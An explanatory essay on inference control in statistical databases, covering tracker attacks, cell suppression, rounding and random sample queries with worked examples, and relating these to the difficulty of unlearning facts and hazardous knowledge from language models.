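# Inference control in databases and statistical disclosure as precedents for knowledge that can be rederived

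## Access control, inference control and unlearning

Inference control is the part of computer security that deals with what people can work out from data they may legitimately see. It complements access control, which determines who may read which item, because someone who may not read an item can sometimes calculate it from others. Census offices have worked on this problem for decades, and computer scientists joined them around 1970. Developers of large language models now face a similar problem when they try to remove a fact or a body of knowledge from a model while keeping nearly everything else.

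*Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlörer, 1983) begins with the example of an electrical engineering department that has one female professor. If someone releases the total salary of all the department's professors and the total for the men, subtracting the second from the first gives her salary. Denning and Schlörer call the task of preventing such indirect disclosures the inference problem, a name still used today.

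Different defences are needed to stop people from reading an item and to stop them from deriving it. A password on the payroll file stops a colleague from looking up the salary, but not from working it out by subtraction, which doesn't require opening the file.

Denning had given a numerical example of the same trick a year earlier, in her textbook *Cryptography and Data Security* (1982). Her invented university has a database of 13 students, four of them in electrical engineering. The grade points of those four add up to 12.0, and those of the three men among them add up to 9.5, so the fourth student, Baker, has a grade point of 2.5. Neither sum is sensitive under a policy that counts a figure as sensitive only if it describes a single person, but the university has to withhold at least one of them to protect Baker. This deprives the public of a harmless figure about other people, and every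 method of inference control involves some version of that loss.

### The parts of an inference channel

An inference channel is a route by which someone derives a protected item from data they are allowed to see. Its three parts are the released data, the person's background knowledge, and a rule that connects the two to the protected item. In Baker's case, the released data are the two sums. The background knowledge is that Baker is a woman who studies electrical engineering; without it, the sums would not show whose grade point 2.5 is. Denning holds that disclosure about a person always requires such knowledge, to match the value to a name. The rule is that a group's total equals the sum of its parts' totals.

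The attacker also has to know that Baker is the only woman in electrical engineering, which might be common knowledge on campus. If it isn't, the attacker can work out that there is only one woman from two more harmless figures, the number of students in the subject (four) and the number of men (three). Information from one channel can thus serve as background knowledge for the next.

Inference rules need not be arithmetic. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues (1996), in a technical report for the US National Computer Security Center, list deduction, generalising from examples, analogy and rules of thumb among the ways people infer things. They also list what people infer from, including the names of a database's tables and columns, the absence of an expected record, a value that changes over time, and common sense. A security officer can inspect the released data but cannot inspect everything a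 reader already knows.

Designers have dealt with users' outside knowledge in two ways. Some make a "closed-world assumption", that the database contains both the conclusion and everything used to infer it. Ashby and colleagues point out that a real adversary will also use outside information. Other designers make a worst-case assumption about what the user already knows. In Denning's example, the designers of a mechanism for the student database might assume that the user knows the sex, subject and class of every student and the grades of some of them.

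Ashby and colleagues observe in their report that an inference of this kind does not break through any security mechanism, because it comes from the information itself and what the information means. They also observe that the inference gives the same result whether or not the protected item is still in the database, or ever was. If the registrar erased Baker's record after publishing the two sums, the subtraction would still give 2.5. Like password protection, deletion therefore acts only on the item and leaves the inference channel open.

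### Kinds of disclosure

Disclosure means learning something about a protected value from released data. Denning defines it with the measure of uncertainty from information theory, entropy, which counts in bits. Write $q$ for the protected statistic, $K$ for what the user already knows and $R$ for the released statistics. Disclosure occurs whenever

$$H_{K,R}(q) < H_K(q),$$

that is, whenever the user is less uncertain about $q$ with the releases than without them. If four values of $q$ remain and all are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If one remains, it is zero, and the disclosure is exact. Baker's 2.5 is exact.

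Approximate disclosure narrows the range of possible values without revealing the exact one. It can happen even if the university publishes only counts and no sums of grades. Suppose the counts show that electrical engineering has four students, three of whom have a grade point of at least 3.0, and that three of the four are men, all with at least 3.0. Baker, the only woman, must then have a grade point below 3.0. Approximate disclosure can also be probabilistic, as when someone learns with 95% confidence that a value lies in a certain range.

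A separate distinction is between positive disclosure, learning that a value holds, and negative disclosure, learning that it does not. Adam and Wortmann (1989), in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, illustrate both with a hospital. A snooper knows that a certain Mr. X is 42 years old and works for the ABC company. The snooper asks how many male patients of that age work there, and the count is 1. The next query adds a condition, a diagnosis of schizophrenia. If the count is still 1, Mr. X has the diagnosis. If it drops to 0, he does not. The second result may look like a lucky escape for Mr. X, but the snooper has still learned something about his medical record, and where only two diagnoses are plausible, ruling one out establishes the other. (The labels vary a little. Adam and Wortmann file negative disclosure under "partial" compromise, and Denning's book treats it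 as a kind of approximate disclosure.)

Taken literally, Denning's inequality would forbid publishing anything. Even the sum of all 13 grade points carries a trace of information about each student. Perfect secrecy is a reasonable goal for a cipher, Denning argues, but for a statistical database it would mean releasing nothing. Her working definition therefore has a threshold. A value is compromised if someone can find an interval $[L, U]$ such that

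$$\Pr(q \in [L, U]) \ge p \quad\text{with}\quad U - L \le k.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $k = 1.0$, an estimate of 2.0 ± 0.5 for Baker's grade point, held with 95% confidence, already counts as disclosure. Someone has to choose $p$ and $k$ by judgment because they cannot be derived mathematically, and the right values may differ from one item to the next.

### Two kinds of database

A statistical database is meant to let people learn about groups without learning about individuals. Its users get counts, sums and averages over a query set, meaning the records that match some description, such as male patients aged 42. A census serves only this statistical purpose, whereas a hospital lets doctors read a patient's whole file but gives researchers only aggregates from the same records. The records in statistical databases hold incomes, credit ratings and diagnoses, and agencies and businesses want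 the totals for planning. Fine detail makes the totals useful but also risky. Adam and Wortmann quote an account of a statistical list of 188 Illinois doctors that the US Census Bureau reportedly gave the American Medical Association in 1963. The Bureau had split the list into more than two dozen categories, and each category by specialty and area, so a reader could identify individual doctors. An obvious precaution is to refuse questions about very small groups, but an attacker can get round it with a tracker, a description that adds extra records to the small group so they can be subtracted later.

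Armed forces, intelligence agencies and their contractors use multilevel secure databases. Every item has a label, such as Confidential or Secret, every user has a clearance, and the software shows each user only the items at or below that clearance. The protected information is often a connection between items that are not themselves secret. In one example from Ashby and colleagues, the names of a company and a government agency are both unclassified, but the fact that the company works for the agency is classified. The main threat is an insider with a low clearance who works out the connection. Labelling more items as secret would make that harder, but it would also keep employees from information they need for their jobs.

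### How a language model holds a fact

A language model has no records to label. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the basic design as layers of small processing units, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. During training, the model processes an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model's output is wrong. The weights come to store what the model has learned. Given the words "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a trained model continues with "German", although it contains no record that reads "Merkel: German".

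*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised picture of what happens instead. As the model processes the name "Michael Jordan", an internal pattern for the man becomes active. Weights connect that pattern to patterns for facts about him, which adds those facts to the information the model carries forward to its answer. Real models are messier because they spread each pattern over many units.

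Language models also appear to spread the retrieval of a fact over many layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. When asking for Angela Merkel's mother tongue, for example, they replaced the model's internal representation of Merkel in some layers with that of Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and checked whether the answer was still "German". They used such swaps to search for a set of layers that gave the right answer but would fail if any one layer were removed. For a majority of facts, the set had more than one layer, often with gaps between them. For most facts, they also found at least one alternative set that could do the same job. These are small models and the answers were single words, so the exact layout may well differ in larger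 systems. Still, this redundancy makes a fact harder to delete, because disabling one set of layers may leave another working. The fact might also be inferred from related facts.

### Unlearning and its two aims

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that designated data or knowledge no longer affects it, without retraining it from scratch. Interest in it grew from about 2016 with the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that lawyers still dispute how far that right applies to trained models. Because a model learns from many people's data, retraining it for each erasure request is impractical.

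Retraining from scratch is the standard for judging unlearning. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, split the training data $D$ into a part to forget, $D_f$, and the remainder, $D_r$. Because training involves chance, the same data can produce somewhat different weights from one run to the next. Unlearning is therefore exact if the altered weights have the same probability distribution as weights trained from scratch on $D_r$ alone. Approximate methods aim to come close to that distribution, under stated assumptions.

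The yardstick measures only the influence of particular records. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Spiderman. A developer could remove every copyrighted picture of him from the training data and retrain from scratch, and the new model might still produce something that looks like him, because generative models go beyond the examples in their data. Many requests also name a fact but no records, and the developer may not know which documents the model learned it from. For such reasons, "unlearning" now also covers suppression, which blocks an output but may leave the underlying knowledge recoverable. Suppression is close to what the database literature calls access control.

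One aim of unlearning is to delete personal facts, such as where someone lives, whom they married or what illness they have. Each such fact fits in a sentence, and the related information that could reveal it is mostly other facts about the same person and the people around them. Researchers call it deep unlearning when the developer also removes enough of those related facts to prevent the inference. The other aim is to remove hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, unlearning can make models substantially safer in such domains, but researchers have so far found it hard to make the removal robust.

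With hazardous knowledge, the related items are a much bigger problem, because they include ordinary science that the developer wants to keep. *UnUnlearning* (2024) notes that a model that can answer essay questions in high-school chemistry has some of the knowledge needed to build a bomb. In another example from the paper, a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from a model. The model still has the concepts of ears, eyes and tails, from which it can construct a cat, and it still has "big" and "striped". Removing "striped" as well would damage what it knows about zebras. The tiger is therefore rederivable knowledge, meaning knowledge that is gone from the model but that someone can work out again from what the model kept.

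A toy example cannot show how often this happens with real hazards. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) treats harmful capabilities that emerge from combinations of knowledge as a critical challenge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can arise in practice from data that a filter has passed as benign.

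In both databases and models, removing an item can fail because related items remain. Removing the professor's salary fails whenever both totals are public and the reader knows that she is the only woman in the department. For the tiger, it depends on whether the model, or the person using it, can combine the idea of a cat with stripes and large size, and on whether anyone has told them that such an animal exists.

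## 1970 to 1980: minimum group sizes and the tracker attack

One of the earliest ways to protect a statistical database was to set a minimum group size. The system refuses to give a count, sum or average for any group with fewer than $k$ records, where the administrator chooses $k$. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) reports that many designers and users believed this rule kept individual records confidential, and shows that someone who asks only permitted questions can almost always calculate the refused answers.

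### A dossier made from counts

Hoffman and Miller, in *Getting a Personal Dossier from a Statistical Data Bank* (1970), had described the kind of attack that the rule guards against. A common proposal at the time was to let data banks return only statistical summaries, and perhaps also to delete names, addresses and Social Security numbers from the files. Hoffman and Miller assumed a data bank that returns only counts, and a user who knows some harmless facts about a man named Richard Roe. Roe is a 39-year-old lawyer in New York City who has four children, has been married twice, graduated from Harvard in 1948 and took a master's degree at MIT in 1950. The user asks how many people fit this description, and the answer is 1. The user then adds a felony conviction to the description, and the new count shows whether Roe has one, as it did for Mr. X's diagnosis in Adam and Wortmann's hospital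 example. By adding other conditions in turn, the user can extract everything the data bank holds on Roe.

A minimum group size stops this attack at the first question, because the system won't report a count of 1. Hoffman and Miller noted that census bureaus already avoided publishing small counts for this reason.

Their other example gets past such a rule. The user knows slightly less about a man called John Doe, and 57 people fit the description. When the user adds the condition of earning more than 50,000 dollars a year, the count is still 57, so all of them, including Doe, must earn more than that. A system with a minimum group size of 50 would have answered both questions. But the trick works only if everyone in the group has the property, which Hoffman and Miller expected only in small groups. They recommended that data banks log all requests and look for suspicious patterns, such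 as many similar questions in a row. They admitted that an attack hidden among ordinary requests would be hard to detect.

### Why the system must also refuse very large groups

Denning and colleagues demonstrate their attacks on an invented college with 12 people. (The Baker in this table is not the student from Denning's textbook.)

| Name | Sex | Department | Position | Salary (thousands of dollars) | Political contribution (dollars) |
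|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 | 200 |
| Dodd | F | Computer science | Professor | 15 | 50 |
| Flynn | F | Statistics | Professor | 22 | 150 |
| Irons | F | Computer science | Student | 3 | 10 |
| Knapp | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 | 100 |
| Adams | M | Computer science | Professor | 20 | 50 |
| Baker | M | Mathematics | Professor | 15 | 100 |
| Engel | M | Statistics | Professor | 18 | 0 |
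| Grady | M | Computer science | Administrator | 10 | 20 |
| Hayes | M | Mathematics | Professor | 18 | 500 |
| Jones | M | Statistics | Administrator | 20 | 15 |
| Lord | M | Computer science | Student | 3 | 0 |

Suppose someone knows that Dodd is a woman and a computer science professor, and wants to know her salary. Nobody else in the college fits that description, so any minimum group size above 1 rules out a direct question. But if the system has only a minimum, the questioner can ask about everyone else. The salaries of all 12 people add up to $194,000, and the salaries of the 11 who are not female computer science professors add up to $179,000. The difference is Dodd's salary, $15,000.

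The same subtraction works for any small group. Write $n$ for the number of records in the database and $\mathrm{COUNT}(C)$ for the number that match a description $C$. If fewer than $k$ records match $C$, then more than $n-k$ records don't, and a statistic about those others gives away the statistic for $C$. The system therefore needs a maximum as well as a minimum, and answers only if

$$k \le \mathrm{COUNT}(C) \le n-k.$$

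With 12 people and $k=2$, the system answers questions only about groups of 2 to 10. The maximum blocks statistics about nearly everyone, though Denning and Schlörer point out that these are not sensitive in themselves. Applied strictly, it even blocks the total for the whole college.

### The individual tracker

Schlörer, in *Identification and Retrieval of Personal Records from a Statistical Data Bank* (1975), found a way round both limits. The questioner splits what they know about the target into two parts, $A$ and $B$. For Dodd, $A$ could be "female" and $B$ "computer science professor". The tracker $T$ is then "$A$ and not $B$", which describes the women who are not computer science professors. Since the women in the college consist of that group plus Dodd, the questioner can subtract one from the other:

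$$q(C) = q(A) - q(T).$$

Here $q$ stands for any count or sum, and $C$ for the full description "female computer science professor". The counts are 5 and 4, which confirms that only one person fits the description. The salary totals are 90 and 75, so Dodd's salary is 15. The system answers all these questions because both groups are within the size limits.

Schlörer's own version used only counts, so the questioner had to test guesses at the salary. To test 25,000 dollars, the questioner asks how many women either earn that amount or are not computer science professors. The answer is 4, the same as for the tracker alone, so Dodd doesn't earn 25,000. With 15,000 the answer rises to 5, so that is her salary. Denning and colleagues credit Palme with the quicker version that uses sums.

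When no split gives two groups that are large enough, the questioner can add the same unrelated records to both groups, and the extra records cancel out in the subtraction. Denning and Schlörer give a simple example from a table of counts, in which a forbidden group of one is next to a group of seven. The count for the two groups together is 8, so subtracting the larger group's count gives the forbidden one, $8-7=1$.

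The individual tracker works only if the questioner knows enough to single out the target. Someone who knows only that Dodd is a woman in computer science gets a count of 2, because Irons fits too. That person can find out that one of the two women earns $15,000, but not which one. The questioner also has to build a new tracker for each target.

### The general tracker

Denning and colleagues found a kind of tracker that works for everyone in the database. A general tracker is any description $T$ that satisfies

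$$2k \le \mathrm{COUNT}(T) \le n-2k.$$

The tracker doesn't need to be related to the target. In the college with $k=2$, any description that fits between 4 and 8 people works, and "male" fits 7.

The questioner begins by asking about $T$ and about "not $T$", here the men and the women. Adding the two answers gives $Q$, the total for the whole database, which the system would refuse to give directly. For any group $C$ that is too small to ask about,

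$$q(C) = q(C \text{ or } T) + q(C \text{ or not } T) - Q.$$

A record in $C$ belongs to both groups on the right-hand side, so adding the two answers counts it twice. Any other record belongs to only one of them, because it matches either $T$ or "not $T$". The two answers therefore add up to $Q$ plus $q(C)$, and subtracting $Q$ leaves the forbidden statistic.

The size limits block none of these questions. The groups for $T$ and "not $T$" each have between $2k$ and $n-2k$ members, well inside the limits. The group for "$C$ or $T$" has at least $2k$ members, because adding the records in $C$ can't make a group smaller, and fewer than $k+(n-2k)=n-k$, because $C$ has fewer than $k$. The same reasoning covers "$C$ or not $T$".

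In Dodd's case, "$C$ or $T$" describes the seven men plus Dodd, 8 people who earn 119 between them. "$C$ or not $T$" describes the women, who already include Dodd, 5 people who earn 90. The questioner first checks that only one person fits the description of Dodd:

$$8 + 5 - 12 = 1.$$

The salaries then give

$$119 + 90 - 194 = 15,$$

so Dodd earns 15,000 dollars. None of the questions concerned a group of fewer than five people.

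If a group is too large to ask about, the questioner applies the formula to everyone outside it and subtracts the result from $Q$. For example, 11 of the 12 people are men or professors, which is one more than the system allows. Only Irons is neither. The men and Irons together contributed 695 dollars to political causes, the women, including Irons, contributed 510, and the whole college contributed 1,195, which is $Q$. Irons therefore contributed $695+510-1{,}195=10$ dollars, and the other 11 people contributed $1{,}195-10=1{,}185$. In general, a questioner needs two questions to find $Q$ and at most four more to get a statistic the system refuses to give.

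Denning and colleagues stress that a general tracker requires no prior information about anyone in the database. This is true of the calculation, but linking the salary to Dodd still requires background knowledge.

### Raising the minimum

An administrator might respond by choosing a larger $k$. General trackers can't exist if $k$ is more than a quarter of $n$, because $2k$ is then greater than $n-2k$. But even a limit of a quarter is drastic, since in a hospital database with 1,000 patients, the system would refuse every question about fewer than 250 or more than 750 of them. Someone who found a description that fits exactly 500 patients could still calculate all the refused statistics.

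For values of $k$ up to a third of $n$, Denning and colleagues offer the double tracker. It consists of two descriptions, $T$ and $U$, chosen so that everyone who fits $T$ also fits $U$. The number who fit $T$ must lie between $k$ and $n-2k$, and the number who fit $U$ between $2k$ and $n-k$. For a group $C$ that is too small to ask about,

$$q(C) = [q(C \text{ or } T) - q(T)] + [q(U) - q(U \text{ and not } (C \text{ and } T))].$$

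The first bracket gives the statistic for the members of $C$ who don't fit $T$. The second gives it for those who do, because it starts with everyone in $U$ and removes all but the people in both $C$ and $T$.

With $k=4$ in the college of 12, no general tracker can exist, but "mathematician" and "professor" form a double tracker, since all four mathematicians are among the eight professors. Dodd is not a mathematician, so the second bracket is zero. The mathematicians contributed 900 dollars, and together with Dodd they contributed 950, so Dodd contributed 50.

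When $k$ is a third of $n$, the system answers questions for only about a third of possible group sizes. Denning and colleagues did not know whether a uniform method exists for larger $k$. They thought the question was too complex to be worth answering, because such limits would ruin the database for statistical work anyway.

Even then, individual people may not be safe, because a description that doesn't meet the conditions for a general tracker can still work against a particular target. With $k=3$, for instance, a general tracker in the college would have to fit exactly six people. The statistics department has only three members, but it still works against Dodd, who is not one of them. The three members and Dodd together earn 75, everyone outside the department earns 134, and the whole college earns 194, so Dodd earns $75+134-194=15$. The two smaller groups have four and nine members,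 which is within the limits of 3 and 9. Denning, in *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (1980), writes that trackers often defeat size limits even when $k$ is close to half of $n$. If $k$ were exactly half, the system would answer questions only about groups that contain half the database.

### How common trackers are and how hard they are to find

Denning and colleagues proved that a general tracker always exists if the database has at least $4k$ records and users can divide those records into at least $2k+1$ classes that don't overlap, for example by department or year of birth. With $k=2$, eight records and five classes are enough.

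The proof picks out $4k$ records, with at least one from each class. With so many classes and so few records, many classes contribute only one record, so the classes can always be split into two sets that each contain exactly $2k$ of the chosen records. One of these sets serves as the tracker. Its group includes $2k$ chosen records and at most all $n-4k$ of the others, so it has between $2k$ and $n-2k$ members.

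Whether a database with fewer classes has a general tracker depends on the class sizes. With eight records and $k=2$, a tracker has to match exactly four records. If the records fall into two classes of four, each class is a tracker. If one class has five records and three classes have one each, no combination of classes adds up to four, so there is no general tracker.

Raising $k$ also raises the number of classes needed for the guarantee. For the hospital with 1,000 patients and a minimum of 250, it is 501. Users can form many classes by combining characteristics. Schlörer found that ten characteristics could tell apart 98% of the records in a medical database. If the hospital's patients were equally varied, they would form at least 980 classes, more than the guarantee needs. Denning and colleagues find it ironic that variety among the people in a database makes it both more useful for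 statistics and more likely to have a tracker.

The search for an individual tracker is short too. In Schlörer's medical data, 98 of 100 randomly chosen records were unique on ten or fewer characteristics. A questioner who knows ten such characteristics of a patient can split them between the two parts of the description in $2^{10}=1{,}024$ ways. Denning and colleagues therefore estimated that finding an individual tracker takes no more than 1,024 queries. At one query a second, that is about 17 minutes. The figures come from a single medical database, and a stranger would rarely know ten such facts about a patient, but a relative or an employer might.

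Finding a general tracker takes even less knowledge, because the questioner can guess one. According to Denning and colleagues, Schlörer had calculated that often more than 99% of the possible groups are general trackers if all values of each characteristic are equally common. Values in real data are less evenly distributed, and as of 1979 nobody had made a definitive study of how easily people could find trackers in real databases. But a description that fits roughly half the records, such as "male", is an obvious first guess, and a count shows at once how many records it fits. *A Fast Procedure for Finding a Tracker in a Statistical Database* (Denning and Schlörer, 1980) offered a systematic method.

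### Complete secrecy and exact answers

Denning and colleagues conclude that compromising a statistical database is "straightforward and cheap". In their view, nobody can promise both complete secrecy for personal data and exact statistics for every group a user might describe. They did not prove this for every possible database, since the one with classes of five, one, one and one has no general tracker. But that database distinguishes only four kinds of people and would be of little use to most researchers.

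Size limits fail because the system checks one question at a time, while the disclosure comes from the difference between several answers. Friedman and Hoffman tried to fix this by making the system also check the groups that a question implies. Denning and Schlörer explain the drawback of this fix, which is that if a question combines several characteristics, the system has to check every combination of their values, and a single combination that fits only one person makes it withhold the whole table. They still see some value in plain size limits, which are trivial to program, as long as the administrator combines them with other protections.

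The 1979 conclusion rests on three assumptions, and each suggests a possible defence. One is that the system's answers are exact. If the system adds noise, the subtractions give only an estimate.

Schlörer's attack also relies on users being free to choose their groups. It requires a query language with "and" plus either "not" or "or". Denning and colleagues did not consider allowing only "and" a promising defence, because users can make up for the missing operators with arithmetic. To count the people in the college who are men or professors, a user can add the 7 men to the 8 professors and subtract the 4 male professors, which gives 11.

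In her 1980 paper, Denning argues that all the known attacks depend on the user's control over which records go into each group. An administrator can take away some of that control by refusing questions that overlap too much with earlier ones, or by storing the records in fixed blocks and answering questions only about whole blocks. With fixed blocks, even a clever questioner cannot isolate one person, but Denning warns that blocks that are too large or badly chosen can hide a great deal of useful information.

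The remaining assumption is that the database doesn't change during the attack. If the college hired someone after the questioner had worked out the total of 194, that person's salary could make the later subtractions wrong. Frequent changes don't make a database safe, though. Adam and Wortmann warn that snoopers may exploit the differences between successive versions in ways that are hard to foresee. If the college published its total salary bill before and after hiring one person, and nothing else had changed, the difference would be the new employee's salary.

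## 1972 to 1983: suppressing neighbouring cells and adding noise

Trackers work because an online system lets its users choose the groups they ask about. A statistical agency that publishes fixed tables chooses the groups itself and can check every figure before release. But its tables include row and column totals, so a reader can often work out a withheld figure by subtraction. From the early 1970s, statisticians and computer scientists developed two kinds of protection against this. One withholds harmless figures along with the sensitive ones, and the other adds small errors to the published figures.

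### Which cells are sensitive

The agency first has to decide which cells reveal too much about one person or company. The simplest rule sets a minimum number of contributors per cell, usually three, according to the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a guide for European statistical offices. A cell that covers one company reveals that company's figure. If it covers two, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's.

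A cell with many contributors can be just as revealing if one of them is much larger than the rest. Hundepool and colleagues imagine a region with 51 mining companies, one of which has 99% of the turnover. The region's total is then a close estimate of that company's turnover. A dominance rule therefore treats a cell as sensitive if its $n$ largest contributors account for more than $k$% of the total. The Census Bureau used this rule in the US economic censuses of 1977 and 1982 and kept $n$ and $k$ secret (Census Bureau, 2001).

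A dominance rule that looks only at the largest contributor can miss what the second largest is able to work out. Suppose a cell's total is 100,000 and its two largest companies contribute 50,000 and 49,000. Neither comes near 90% of the total, so the cell passes a rule with $n=1$ and $k=90$. But the second company can subtract its own 49,000 and conclude that its rival contributes at most 51,000, which is only 2% too high. The $p$% rule, which the Census Bureau later adopted, deals with this case. It makes a cell sensitive if

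$$X - x_1 - x_2 < \frac{p}{100}\,x_1,$$

where $X$ is the total and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two largest contributions. The left-hand side is what all the smaller companies contribute together, and it is also the error in the second company's estimate. With $p=10$ the cell in the example is sensitive, because 1,000 is less than 5,000.

### Hiding a cell and its neighbours

Withholding the sensitive cells themselves is called primary suppression. Complementary suppression means withholding harmless cells as well, so that nobody can compute the sensitive ones from the totals. Lawrence Cox set out the theory in 1980, in *Suppression Methodology and Statistical Disclosure Control*. Denning and Schlörer illustrate the problem with a table of 165 people, in which the rows and columns stand for the values of two characteristics:

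| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 5 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 26 |
| Row 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 | **1** | 23 | 40 |
| Row 3 | 13 | 18 | 2 | 27 | 4 | 64 |
| Row 4 | 9 | 0 | 17 | 3 | 6 | 35 |
| Total | 28 | 25 | 41 | 38 | 33 | 165 |

They treat a count of 1 as sensitive, so the agency has to hide the 1 in row 2, column 4. The count reveals little by itself, since a reader must already know both characteristics of that person to recognise him or her. But a companion table might give total salaries for the same groups, and the same cell there would reveal that person's salary. The arithmetic is the same for both tables.

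Hiding only that cell achieves nothing. The rest of column 4 gives $38-7-27-3=1$, and row 2 gives the same answer. The agency therefore has to hide a second cell in the column and another in the row. Each of these would then be the only gap in its own row or column, so the agency also has to hide the cell where those two lines cross. Suppose it hides row 2, column 1 (a count of 6), row 4, column 4 (3) and row 4, column 1 (9). Writing $x_{24}$ for the count in row 2, column 4, and so on, a reader can subtract the published cells from the totals to get

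$$x_{21}+x_{24}=7, \qquad x_{41}+x_{44}=12,$$

$$x_{21}+x_{41}=15, \qquad x_{24}+x_{44}=4.$$

There are four equations for four unknowns, but one equation is redundant, because the first two add up to the same sum as the last two. One unknown therefore remains free. If the sensitive count is $x$, then

$$x_{24}=x, \quad x_{21}=7-x, \quad x_{44}=4-x, \quad x_{41}=8+x.$$

No count can be negative, so $x$ must be between 0 and 4. The totals fit each of those five values equally well.

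The interval depends on which neighbours the agency hides. If it hid the cells that link row 2 to row 1 and column 4 to column 2, the three harmless counts would cover 14 people instead of 18, but the interval would narrow to between 0 and 3. Using row 3 and column 5 would widen the interval to between 0 and 24, but the harmless counts hidden would cover 54 people.

### Larger tables and the cheapest pattern

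In a larger table with many gaps, a reader can find the interval by linear programming. The reader treats each hidden cell as an unknown, writes an equation for each total, and adds any limits known in advance, such as that no cell is negative. Solving for the smallest and largest values a cell can take under these constraints gives its interval. The agency can run the same calculation before publishing and hide more cells if an interval is too narrow.

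The intervals depend on what the agency assumes readers know. Fischetti and Salazar's *Solving the Cell Suppression Problem on Tabular Data with Linear Constraints* (2001) uses a table of company investments with four hidden cells, including a sensitive one whose value is 22 million guilders. A reader who knows only that investments can't be negative can work out that this cell is between 5 and 30 million. If readers can already estimate each hidden figure to within 50% of its true value, the interval narrows to 18 to 26 million.

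The agency gives each cell a weight and looks for the safe pattern of hidden cells with the lowest total weight. Finding that pattern is much harder than checking whether a given pattern is safe. Even in the small table above, there are $2^{19}$, or 524,288, ways to choose which of the other 19 inner cells to hide. With several sensitive cells, the agency can't solve for each one separately and combine the results, because one harmless cell may help to protect several sensitive ones. Fischetti and Salazar note that the problem is strongly NP-hard, which makes it very unlikely that any method can find the best pattern quickly for every table. They had solved two-dimensional tables with up to 250,000 cells on a personal computer, but tables with more dimensions, or sets of tables that share cells, lack the structure that made this possible.

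Agencies must also judge how much weight to give to publishing each cell. If every cell has the same weight, the chosen pattern hides as few cells as possible, but Hundepool and colleagues report that it often hides many of the largest ones, which users tend to need most. Agencies therefore often base the weight on a cell's value or its number of contributors.

A wide interval doesn't always protect a cell either. If the only two hidden cells in a row each contain one company, an outsider may be able to place each figure only within a wide interval. But each company knows its own figure and can subtract it from the sum of the two to find the other's. An agency can also reveal a cell hidden in one table by publishing it in another, so it has to protect tables that share cells as a group.

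### Merging categories

An agency can combine rows or columns instead of leaving gaps, which Denning and Schlörer call grouping. Merging columns 4 and 5 replaces the 1 and the 23 in row 2 with a single count of 24. Merging rows 1 and 2 would also work, giving a count of 8 in column 4. An online system could offer both merged tables, but a reader who compared them would learn that the sensitive count is between 1 and 8. The designers have to fix the permitted groupings in advance and arrange them in a hierarchy, because letting users choose their own would allow them to isolate people again.

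Partitioning applies the same idea to the records themselves by storing them in fixed blocks that no question can split. It withholds more information than grouping does. If the blocks combine columns 4 and 5, the system can no longer give the separate totals for those columns, 38 and 33, even though neither is sensitive. Adding dummy records to blocks that are too small reduces the need to merge them, but makes counts and averages inaccurate. A variant called microaggregation replaces each block with several copies of an imaginary average member and calculates statistics from those.

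### Rounding and sampling

Perturbation keeps more cells available by making them less exact. One way is to round every figure to the nearest multiple of 5. The sensitive 1 becomes 0, which could stand for 0, 1 or 2. But the rounded table doesn't add up. The cells in column 4 become 5, 0, 25 and 5, which sum to 35, but the column total of 38 becomes 40. Denning and Schlörer call this a lack of consistency, and warn that users dislike it and that attackers can sometimes exploit it.

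Nargundkar and Saveland proposed random rounding in 1972. It moves a figure up or down by chance. If a 1 becomes 0 four times out of five and 5 otherwise, its average is still 1, so the rounding introduces no bias. In controlled rounding, the agency chooses the directions so that the rounded cells add up to the rounded totals. In the example, it would publish 35 instead of 40 for column 4. In 1983 this took too much computation for each question, but it suited tables that an agency prepared in advance.

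Sampling is another source of uncertainty. The US Census Bureau released the 1960 census on tape as a sample of one record in 1,000, so a snooper who found a matching record could not be sure whose it was. Such a small fraction is no use in a small database. Denning therefore proposed random sample queries, in which the system draws a large sample from the group that each question concerns and calculates the answer from that. If it keeps each record with probability $p$, the typical relative error in an estimated count for a group of $n$ people is

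$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

With $p=0.5$ and 100 people, the error is 10%. With $p=0.9375$ and about 670 people, it is 1%.

These small errors ruin a tracker attack, because the attacker subtracts large, slightly wrong figures from each other to find a very small one. Denning simulated 50 such attacks on a database of 1,000 records, with $p=0.9375$. On average, the estimates of how many records matched the target's description were off by more than seven times the true value. Direct questions about very small groups remained dangerous because the sample would usually include everyone in them, so she recommended keeping a minimum group size as well.

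### Averaging attacks and repeatable noise

If a system adds fresh random noise to each answer, an attacker can ask the same question repeatedly and take the average. The errors tend to cancel, and the average of $m$ answers has a typical error $\sqrt{m}$ times smaller than that of a single answer. For random sample queries, the standard error of the average is $\sqrt{n(1-p)/(pm)}$ people. To pin down the true count to a 95% confidence interval one person wide, the attacker needs

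$$m \ge 3.92^2 \times \frac{1-p}{p} \times n$$

answers. For a group of 100, this means about 100 answers if $p=0.9375$, and more than 1,500 if $p=0.5$. Large groups are thus harder to attack, although their statistics have smaller relative errors.

Denning responded by making the noise repeatable. The system derives the random choices from the question, so the same question always gets the same sample and the same answer. An attacker can still try rewording the question. "Men aged 50 or over" describes the same people as "everyone except women and people under 50", but a simple system would draw a new sample for the second wording. No efficient general method exists for recognising that two descriptions are logically equivalent. Denning therefore derived the random choices from the matching records, which requires going through them twice.

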